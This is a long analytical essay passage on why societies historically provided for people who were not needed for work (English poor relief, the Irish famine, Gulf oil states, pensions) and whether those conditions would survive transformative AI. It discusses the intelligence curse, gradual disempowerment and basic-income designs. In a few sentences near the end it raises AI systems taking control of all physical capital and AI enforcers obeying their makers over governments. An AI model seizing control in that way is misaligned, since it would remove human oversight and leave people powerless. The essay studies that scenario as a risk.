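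But pensioners, whom nobody expects to return to work, now receive far more than those labourers did. Migrants do most of the work in the richest Gulf states but get no share of the oil income. Future need for people's labour was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for provision.

England cut relief even when better food would probably have made poor people more productive. Lindert cites research suggesting that the poorest tenth or fifth of people in England and France in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries could have worked more if they had eaten more. The whole economy would have gained, but local ratepayers would have paid for the extra food.

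Demand for labour helped people more through wages than through relief. Handloom weavers prospered without votes or government help before power looms spread, a period Allen calls their "golden age" in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*. In Ireland, the number of farm labourers fell by about a quarter between 1841 and 1851, and Ó Gráda finds that famine survivors had more bargaining power and higher living standards.

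Military service has an even older link with provision. According to Lindert, governments that supported anyone before the late eighteenth century usually supported their own employees, especially soldiers, and often gave them land as a pension. The two world wars later helped to extend benefits to civilians across much of Western Europe. But Lindert traces the American and Swedish welfare states to the peacetime depression of the 1930s, and Bismarck also introduced his insurance laws in peacetime. Many Irishmen served in the British army in the 1840s, but the government still closed Ireland's soup kitchens during the famine.

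*Mass Warfare and the Welfare State* (Obinger and Petersen, 2017) reports that scholars still disagree about how much war shaped welfare states. It separates the effects of preparing for war, fighting it and recovering from it. In these cases, war does more to explain how broad later benefits were than why they were introduced.

### Organised threats

People in power sometimes responded to threats with relief and sometimes with force. Oman's new sultan built schools and clinics to prevent a revolution, and Norwegian employers accepted the eight-hour day when they feared a revolution. After the Swing riots, the British government sent troops, and Parliament cut relief within four years.

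Eibl and Hertog's theory helps to explain the difference. They expect a government to make lasting concessions only when it faces a permanent organisation that can recruit members and learn over time, because the government can wait for a brief protest to end. The Swing rioters had no such organisation.

The British records from Oman are unusually useful for judging how serious the threat was, because it is easy to assume a threat was serious once a government has made concessions.

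A threat can be nonviolent. In Eibl and Hertog's data, countries had a civil war in only 14 percent of the years in which they faced a serious movement against the political system. Nimah Mazaheri's study of oil states, which linked violent protest to less welfare, also linked peaceful protest to more welfare.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, benefits stop once the threat of revolution passes. Norway's abandoned pension plan fits this model, but Oman's schools and clinics do not. Some governments provided for people without facing any such threat. Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and Norway began saving its oil income in the 1990s, when politicians in both countries needed the votes of people who would benefit.

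### Partial and full voting rights

Giving the vote to only some people could leave those without it worse off. Parliament cut English poor relief two years after it gave more ratepayers the vote. Andersen and colleagues write that such cuts worked partly by making people give up civil and political rights to receive relief.

The statistical evidence is less clear. *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England* (Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, 2010) and Chapman's study reach opposite conclusions about middle-class voters in English towns, and neither measured poor relief. Partial reform can plausibly hurt people who still have no vote, but these cases do not show that it usually does.

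Full voting rights helped but did not guarantee support. American factory workers could vote, but they were a small minority and got little compensation. Nearly all of Alaska's voters receive the oil dividend, yet legislators have cut it and kept their seats. Some dictatorships, including Franco's Spain, expanded pensions without free elections.

Support was most secure where recipients could vote and the public believed they had earned it. American pensioners meet both conditions. Very poor old people without a work record can vote too, but the federal programme for them pays at most about half the average pension.

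Children are a useful comparison with pensioners because they cannot vote and have paid no contributions. Lindert observes that rich countries have reduced poverty much more among the old than among the young, and that the United States, Japan, Italy and Greece have moved away from investing in the young while maintaining transfers to the old. But parents can vote with their children in mind, and nearly everyone expects to grow old, so the difference in treatment does not measure the effect of votes or contributions alone.

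### Legal rights and membership

The legal right to poor relief in England did more to keep relief in existence than to protect its value. Malthus wanted to abolish relief gradually by refusing it to every child born after a certain date. The 1834 commission did not go that far. According to Boyer, it wrote that refusing relief to someone in danger of dying would be "repugnant to the common sentiments of mankind", unless the person could have earned a living. Parliament kept the right to relief, but many able-bodied people could now get it only by entering a workhouse.

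Laws also gave little protection when legislators could change or ignore them, as with Alaska's dividend formula. People could survive without a legal right to relief, since able-bodied Highlanders had none and fared better than the Irish.

Even generous systems usually excluded outsiders. Lindert reports that some Dutch guilds in the late eighteenth century paid old-age benefits worth 20 to 50 percent of a typical wage, but only to their members, who were mainly middle-class craftsmen. English parishes sent some poor newcomers away, and Gulf rulers still exclude migrants from citizens' benefits. In a rare exception, the Free Church delivered oatmeal to Catholics on Barra. Alaska also pays its dividend to permanent residents who are not citizens.

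Lindert finds that ethnic and religious divisions tend to reduce public support for the poor, because better-off people resent paying for a group they see as "them". He notes that the pattern does not hold everywhere. South Korea, for example, has few ethnic divisions but spends less on social programmes than would be expected for its income.

Legal membership was not enough to protect people either. The Irish were subjects of the United Kingdom, and many of the disabled people whom Nazi doctors killed were German citizens. Their rulers may never have regarded them as full members of the community, but that explanation becomes circular if the main evidence for it is that the state neglected or killed them.

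### The wealth of the payer

Wealth alone did not bring provision. England was richer in 1881 than in 1831 but spent a much smaller share of its income on poor relief. Equatorial Guinea's rulers kept most of the oil money for themselves. Nazi Germany killed patients whose care would have cost about 0.1 percent of national income.

Income differences also leave much of today's variation unexplained. Lindert finds that former Soviet-bloc countries spend a larger share of their income on social programmes than Japan, Sweden or the United States did at similar income levels. Wealth still limits how much a country can give. A poor country might prevent starvation but could not pay everyone a pension that would count as decent in Norway.

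National wealth also helped only if the government spent it on relief. In Ireland, the government spent £5 million on public works, then funded soup kitchens with loans that Irish landowners and farmers had to repay through the poor rates, according to the broadcaster RTÉ. Ruined districts therefore had to pay for their own relief, a problem Britain avoided in the 1930s by funding unemployment relief nationally.

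Payers sometimes chose an expensive form of relief, the workhouse, to discourage claims. Lindert estimates that administration often took a quarter of spending on workhouse relief, because staff supervised the inmates and provided for all their needs. In rich countries today, administration takes less than 3 percent of spending on public pensions.

### Survival, a decent income and a say

A system can keep people alive without giving them a decent income, and even one that provides a decent income may give them no influence over the rules.

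| Group | Survival | Decent income | Say in the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English parish poor before 1834 | Mostly | Rarely | Very little |
| Irish poor during the famine | About a million people died | No | No |
| Highland crofters during the famine | Nearly all survived | No | No |
| Retired workers in rich democracies | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Citizens of Qatar | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Displaced American factory workers | Mostly | Often not from benefits | Yes, as a small minority |

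Survival sometimes depended on the sympathy of people who owed the recipients nothing. In Ireland, according to RTÉ, Quakers and other humanitarian groups pressed the government before it opened the soup kitchens. Charity also did much to prevent mass starvation in the Highlands, but the recipients' standard of living was very low. Hunter quotes a clergyman who visited South Uist in the summer of 1847 and saw children with hollow eyes and swollen bellies, which are signs of severe malnutrition.

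In these cases, securing a decent income usually required leverage over a government with a large budget, through votes in Britain and Norway or the fear of revolt in Oman. Sympathy did not secure one in any of them. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait live well but have little power to stop their rulers from changing the terms of provision or, in Kuwait, from revoking their citizenship.

Voting gave people the most reliable say in the terms of relief, but governments often denied the vote to the people who depended on them most. Cottrell-Sundevall and Kristjánsdóttir's *Suffrage, Capital, and Welfare* traces economic barriers to voting in ten established or aspiring democracies, before and after they introduced what they called universal suffrage. English paupers who lost their vote for the Poor Law guardians when they took relief gave up a say in its terms for a better chance of survival.

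### How far eight cases can show causes

Eight cases can disprove a general rule more easily than they can establish one. Equatorial Guinea is enough to refute the claim that wealth always brings provision, and Oman is enough to refute the claim that only democracies provide. It is much harder to show how much each condition contributed. If each of the seven conditions were simply present or absent, they could combine in

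2⁷ = 128

ways. The cases would cover only a small fraction of these even if Ireland, the Highlands and each oil state counted separately. They are also not a random sample, because historians write more about famines, riots and major reforms than about places where little changed.

The best evidence about causes comes from changes within one place, rather than differences between places such as Victorian England and modern Kuwait. For example, Oman adopted a new policy after the coup of 1970, and Chapman found that English relief rose after the voting reform of 1894.

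Some conditions occurred together too often for their effects to be separated. Between about 1870 and 1948, workers in Western Europe gained unions and votes while their countries became richer and better at collecting taxes. States also needed them to serve in mass armies. Lindert adds that the world wars and the Great Depression gave people a stronger sense of shared risk. The growth of European welfare states fits all these explanations, and we cannot tell from these cases how much provision would have survived if one or two of the conditions had been missing.

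## Whether those conditions would hold under transformative AI

Transformative AI could remove several of the conditions behind past poor relief at once. If machines could do nearly all work, including policing and fighting, most people would gain nothing by striking or refusing to join an army, and governments would have less to fear from a revolt. People might still have votes, legal rights and the sympathy of those who owned the machines. Pessimists and optimists disagree mainly about how well these alone would protect them.

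### The intelligence curse

The pessimistic argument has five steps:

1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people for two main reasons. People produce taxes and profits, and they can remove or harm those in power.
2. Once AI does nearly all work more cheaply, spending on people's education, health and wages no longer earns a return.
3. Governments get their revenue from AI companies instead of from workers.
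4. AI also does the work of police, soldiers and officials, so strikes, mutinies and revolts lose most of their force.
5. Governments and companies that keep spending on people fall behind rivals that spend the money on more AI.

If all five steps are right, support for people would shrink even without anyone wishing them harm. Proponents call this the intelligence curse, by analogy with the resource curse in oil states. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil states still need some human workers and guards, and oil eventually runs out.

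*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup or a rebellious AI. Governments now depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the legal system. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government risks losing their loyalty if it badly mistreats the people they come from. Automated forces would remove both limits and could stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

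This creates a problem for the usual remedy of taxing AI and paying everyone an income. People would keep their living standards but depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens.

Democracy may be vulnerable for similar reasons. It has been common for only about two centuries, and one theory is that industrialisation made the rich more willing to accept it, because factories are harder than land to seize and divide and because employers wanted educated workers. Full automation could make the rich less willing again, since they would no longer need those workers and a large class living on transfers would have a strong reason to vote for higher taxes.

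*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and survived, and assesses how automation would affect each cause. It concludes that the greatest threats to democracy are rising inequality and the automation of work, followed by the automation of armies. AI might also remove an old weakness of dictatorships by processing the amount of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

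Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with more armed citizens are not much more democratic. This is weak evidence, because workers have also threatened governments with strikes and crowds. The review is qualitative and gives no probability that democracies will fail. It suggests that rulers who no longer needed their people might still provide basic services to stay popular, as Gulf governments do. People could therefore lose their say in government and still have enough to live on.

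### Reasons to expect support to continue

Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic view may be too fatalistic, given how much rich countries already spend on the old and disabled. They also explain how the rich alone could sustain such transfers. Each rich person would pay taxes because the others' taxes fund a legal system that punishes evasion.

Suppose, for example, that 100 owners each owe $1 million a year, and the courts fine evaders $5 million but can operate only if at least 60 owners pay. While the others pay, an owner who stops saves $1 million and loses $5 million, so all 100 pay. If 41 stopped at the same time, the fines would end and the other 59 would have no reason to keep paying.

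Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a shock or a new agreement among the wealthy could upset a similar arrangement based on philanthropy. Tax-funded transfers have a further weakness, because the wealthy could end them while still paying for the courts that protect their own property. Today's transfers to the old and disabled do not depend on such an arrangement alone, because many recipients vote and have working relatives.

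Another reply is that people in democracies will keep the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, argues that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and could direct redistribution to people who lose their jobs. But pessimists doubt that elections would still determine what the state does.

The writer Scott Alexander gives a more careful version of this reply in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Voters may reject wealth taxes while they think growth needs capitalism, but feel differently about taxing "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Alexander thinks it pretty likely that governments would step in. This assumes either that they control powerful AI or that so many groups have it that none can overthrow the state.

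Alexander also suggests that the world may become so rich that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, would let poor people live extremely well. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) half-jokingly concludes that, even if a few owners end up with everything, the worst outcome for anyone is to own a moon in one of his galaxies.

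### What a minimum income would cost

Suppose a minimum income for everyone costs 20 percent of national output today. If output grows tenfold while the population and the real value of the payment stay the same, the cost falls to 2 percent. More generally, the share of output needed is

*s* = *s*₀ × *N* × *P* / *G*,

where *s*₀ is the share needed today. *N* is the number of times by which the population has grown, and *G* is the same figure for output. *P* is the number of times by which the things people need have risen in price relative to everything else.

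At ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, output would take about 116 years to increase tenfold. At 15 percent, the rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it would take 16 to 17 years, which is still longer than people who lost their wages early could wait. After five years of 15 percent growth, the minimum would still cost about 10 percent of output, more than rich countries now spend on public pensions.

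Necessities could also become more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems may compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. If the prices of housing, food and heating quadrupled relative to other goods, then after tenfold growth the minimum would cost 8 percent of output instead of 2 percent.

The cost falls only because the payment falls behind average income, as a pension does when it rises only with prices. If the payment kept pace, it would always cost 20 percent. Growiec and colleagues predict that capital owners would lobby to make a basic income grow more slowly than output.

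*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises the wages of some workers and lowers those of workers it can replace. Total output rises, so taxing the first group to compensate the second could leave both better off. But as the wage gap grows, the tax rate has to keep rising to stop the gap in living standards from widening. For example, suppose the two groups are equal in size and the goal is for the better-paid group to have only twice as much as the other after taxes and transfers. The better-paid group must give up about 17 percent of its wages if they are four times as high as the other group's, and 30 percent if they are twenty times as high. In this model some people still earn good wages, which would not be true under full automation.

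A low cost makes support easier to give but does not make anyone willing to give it, as Nazi Germany and the Irish famine showed. The 2 percent would still buy as much as the 20 percent did before growth, so a government in an arms race might prefer to spend it on data centres.

If the rich gave voluntarily, whether their donations could fund the minimum would depend heavily on the share of income they gave. At the American rate of giving to welfare in 1927, about 0.1 percent of national income, output would have to grow 200-fold before donations were enough. If donors gave 10 percent, output would only have to double.

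### Which conditions would weaken

Workers' bargaining power would weaken most, since transformative AI by definition makes their work cheap to replace. How far it fell would depend on whether any essential tasks still required people. In Growiec and colleagues' model, workers move into those tasks, wages there rise, and labour keeps a substantial share of income. The share falls towards zero only if AI can do every essential task. Even if such tasks remained, not everyone could move into them, just as older handloom weavers struggled to change trades.

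Governments would also need fewer soldiers. Von Knebel does not expect drones to replace human forces completely in the near future, but thinks automated warfare would remove governments' reason to offer people political rights in return for military service. War could then no longer lead governments to expand benefits as it did in the 1940s.

The effect of AI on the threat of revolt is harder to predict. Surveillance would make organisers easier to catch, and automated police would be less likely than human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. But von Knebel cites a forecast that autonomous weapons will become widely available outside governments within two decades. Rulers might then still fear their citizens, although terrorists would have the same weapons. Revolt was an unreliable way to win support even when governments depended on human soldiers.

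People do not need a job to vote, and mass displacement could make displaced people's votes more powerful. They would be the majority if most people lost their wages, whereas displaced American factory workers were a small minority. But in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote secures transfers only because nobody can take it away, and automation would make it easier to take away. Von Knebel cites a study that found that only about a fifth of democracies that began to slide towards autocracy avoided a breakdown.

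Wealth can also weaken the vote without abolishing it. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that AI is arriving in a United States where a handful of billionaires already have enormous political influence. He thinks AI would have done less damage in the more equal America of the 1950s, and that its effects will probably be worse now unless they provoke a pushback.

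Legal rights would last only as long as someone enforced them and those with the power to repeal them chose not to. If AI systems enforced them, it would matter whom those systems obeyed. Alexander therefore suggests checking whether they are instructed to follow the company that made them or the government when the two conflict. Growiec and colleagues consider a worse case, in which AI systems take control of all physical capital and human redistribution policy becomes irrelevant.

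Automation would not directly weaken people's sense of obligation to help others. Helping would cost them less, and they could hardly blame displaced people for losing their jobs to machines. But support for pensioners is now strengthened by respect for their past work and by voters' expectation of needing help themselves, and both motives would be weaker. In the 1840s, people who felt obliged to help kept many Highlanders alive but did not give them a decent income. There is no good evidence on how much more people would give if they were vastly richer.

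### Displaced people who are educated and can vote

Many people displaced by AI may be more educated and politically influential than the spinners and weavers were. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Hall, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that AI could affect programmers, customer service staff and data-entry workers most, and cooks, mechanics and bartenders hardly at all. This finding may not predict who loses their job first, because a complex office job combines many tasks, some of them hard to automate. Simpler jobs could disappear sooner.

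Job losses can also change the votes of people who still have work. Hall cites research suggesting that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbours and people like them.

Jacobs found a modest link between fear of AI and support for redistribution among some British workers. Among those who valued their jobs mainly for a sense of community, a one standard deviation stronger belief that AI would replace their job was associated with 0.12 standard deviations more support for redistribution. The association was also positive among workers who cared most about status. These are correlations, so they do not show that losing a job to AI would have the same effect.

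Politicians have said little about compensating these voters. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and classified politicians' proposed responses to AI's effects on work.

| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Helping firms and the state adopt AI, and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting AI | 21.8% |
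| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income | 2.3% |

The few mentions of compensation came mostly from left-wing parties. Radical-right parties mainly supported AI adoption, although earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for them. Parties might change their priorities if many more people lost their jobs. But the results fit the American experience with Chinese imports, where politicians found they could win displaced workers' votes without offering them larger benefits.

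### How fast AI could displace workers

Hall reports that Amodei has warned AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute mostly expected much less, with unemployment of 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. They disagreed widely about later decades. In the rapid scenario, their forecasts for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from about 45 to 65 percent.

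Faster change would give governments less time to build a system of support, but it might make displaced people harder to ignore. Parliament could wait out the slow decline of handloom weaving. If millions of people lost their wages within a few years, they would share a grievance and could vote on it at the same election.

The rich might resist poor relief more than they did in the 1930s. Hall argues that the New Deal, Roosevelt's reform programme, was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite as well as farmers and the unemployed. AI could instead make the rich much richer while other people lose their jobs.

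Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on AI use and conclude that governments should pass it before losing the incentive to look after citizens. An early tax would help only if later governments kept it, as later Norwegian governments kept the eight-hour day.

### People in countries that cannot tax AI

Most people live outside the few countries where the leading AI companies are based. In Growiec and colleagues' model, profits that go to foreign owners do as little for a country's people as profits that an autonomous AI keeps for itself. A country could tax its residents' use of foreign AI, but Growiec and colleagues think many of the proposed policies would require international cooperation because companies and capital can move to places with lower taxes.

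A rich country might be able to support everyone on Earth but have little reason to. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, roughly as the United States does now, and a minimum income for everyone on Earth costs 20 percent of today's world output. Providing it would take 80 percent of the country's present output, but only 8 percent after its economy had grown tenfold. Foreigners have no votes there, and past relief systems usually excluded outsiders, even those living nearby. People in poor countries would therefore depend heavily on the generosity of foreigners, which has been the least reliable basis for a decent income.

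### Jobs in late 2026

American data suggest that AI has begun to affect some workers but show no sign of mass displacement. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from a lack of hiring rather than layoffs. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

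*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026) reports that since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among young people. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing their jobs faster than before.

By contrast, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when it counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed. Both findings can be true, since many graduates work in occupations that AI has hardly affected.

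Companies have also attributed some layoffs to AI. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted about 208,000 of these between May 2023 and October 2026. That is a small number for the American economy, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

If AI mainly reduces hiring, existing benefits will not cover many of the people it affects. American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, so graduates who cannot find a first job usually do not qualify.

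### What AI companies and billionaires propose

The leading AI companies have started to propose ways to share the gains. OpenAI's plan of April 2026 included a public wealth fund, taxes on returns from AI and on automated labour, and a four-day week without a cut in pay. According to Hall, Anthropic suggested public funds, taxes on computing power and "Automation Adjustment Assistance" in October 2025. The assistance proposal was modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress had let lapse in 2022.

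Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities affected by AI. That would be about $167 for each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. Elon Musk has called for the federal government to pay everyone a "universal high income". Jeff Bezos would abolish federal income tax for the poorer half of earners, which would not help someone with no income.

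In January 2026, Amodei urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth. He warned that if they did not support good taxes, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob." He was appealing to the same fear that led some past elites to make concessions. His argument works only while the public can still impose taxes the rich dislike. If AI took that power away, self-interested billionaires would no longer have this reason to support them.

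Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, thinks governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments, according to Irwin and Brown. He would use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in care, education and public services, because workers can demand better wages when employers compete for them. This could preserve workers' bargaining power as long as people do such work better than machines. After that, publicly funded jobs would be another transfer, much like many government jobs in the Gulf.

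### Whether companies can offer a lasting settlement

Hall doubts that AI companies can design a lasting settlement before the people affected have organised to demand one. He points out that Roosevelt's government designed the New Deal under pressure from strikers, the Townsend movement and the populist politician Huey Long. He also thinks the public would see the companies' plans as an opening offer from people who want to protect their own position. Once many people had lost their jobs, they would probably demand much more, such as bans on AI in some industries.

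The historical evidence mostly supports Hall, but people in power have sometimes designed support that lasted. Bismarck's insurance outlived him, although workers came to help run and defend it. Hall's argument also raises a problem of timing. If people win a lasting settlement only by organising and bargaining, they need to do so before AI has made their work unnecessary. Yet Hall expects a real backlash only after unemployment has risen by about two percentage points and the public blames AI. He admits that this figure is arbitrary, and he based it on past elections, in which high unemployment usually came with a weak economy.

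Hall would prefer companies to help measure job losses and make commitments that take effect automatically, such as a promise to share profits if unemployment reached a certain level. The choice of measure would matter, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Fairlie and Wu found that including people who wanted a job raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points. A court or government would also need to be able to enforce the promise against a very powerful company.

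### Cash, public funds and individual ownership

Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that would produce most income. That control also affects how easily someone could take the support away.

| Arrangement | Who controls the capital | How people could lose the income |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Private owners | Donors stop giving |
| Universal basic income: the state pays everyone cash | Private owners, whom the state taxes | Legislators cut the payment or let it fall behind average income |
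| Public wealth fund | The state | Legislators spend the returns on something else |
| Universal basic capital: each person owns shares | Citizens, as shareholders | The state taxes or confiscates the shares, or companies stop paying dividends |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Citizens, who can physically shut down machines | Someone disables the switches or seizes the machines |

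Cash and individual ownership can give people exactly the same income. Suppose all income comes from capital, and the state taxes it at a rate *t* and divides the revenue equally. A person's income is

(1 − *t*) × *c* + *t* × *a*,

where *c* is that person's capital income before tax and *a* is the average. With a 30 percent tax, someone who owns nothing gets 30 percent of the average income. Giving everyone an equal slice of 30 percent of all shares would have the same result.

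A government that wanted to save money could reduce a cash payment in an ordinary budget, as Alaska's legislature has done with the oil dividend. It would have to confiscate property from every citizen to take back shares, which would be more visible and might alarm large shareholders too. Shares would also keep pace with the growth of capital automatically, while a basic income would need a rule to do so, which legislators could change.

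A public fund falls somewhere between the two. It would continue to receive dividends if a company moved abroad, and the state could vote as a shareholder. But citizens would still depend on politicians to pass the money on. Norway's fund has worked well under a democratic government, but a less accountable government could keep the returns.

Individual ownership has its own weaknesses. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. Non-voting shares would give people an income but no say in the company. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that even shares in Anthropic or OpenAI would not protect their owners if AI could do all work. That claim is too strong if courts continue to enforce property rights, but shareholders without any other power would depend on the courts to do so.

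The kill switches are meant to solve this problem by giving people something like the power to strike. If the state or a company stopped paying, citizens could turn off the machines they owned. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly as an illustration and warn that ways to destroy critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. A government would also have a strong incentive to disable the switches before it stopped the payments.

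Share ownership could be particularly useful to people in countries without major AI companies. A Kenyan with shares in an American AI company would receive dividends without needing a vote in American elections, though Congress could still tax or freeze those dividends.
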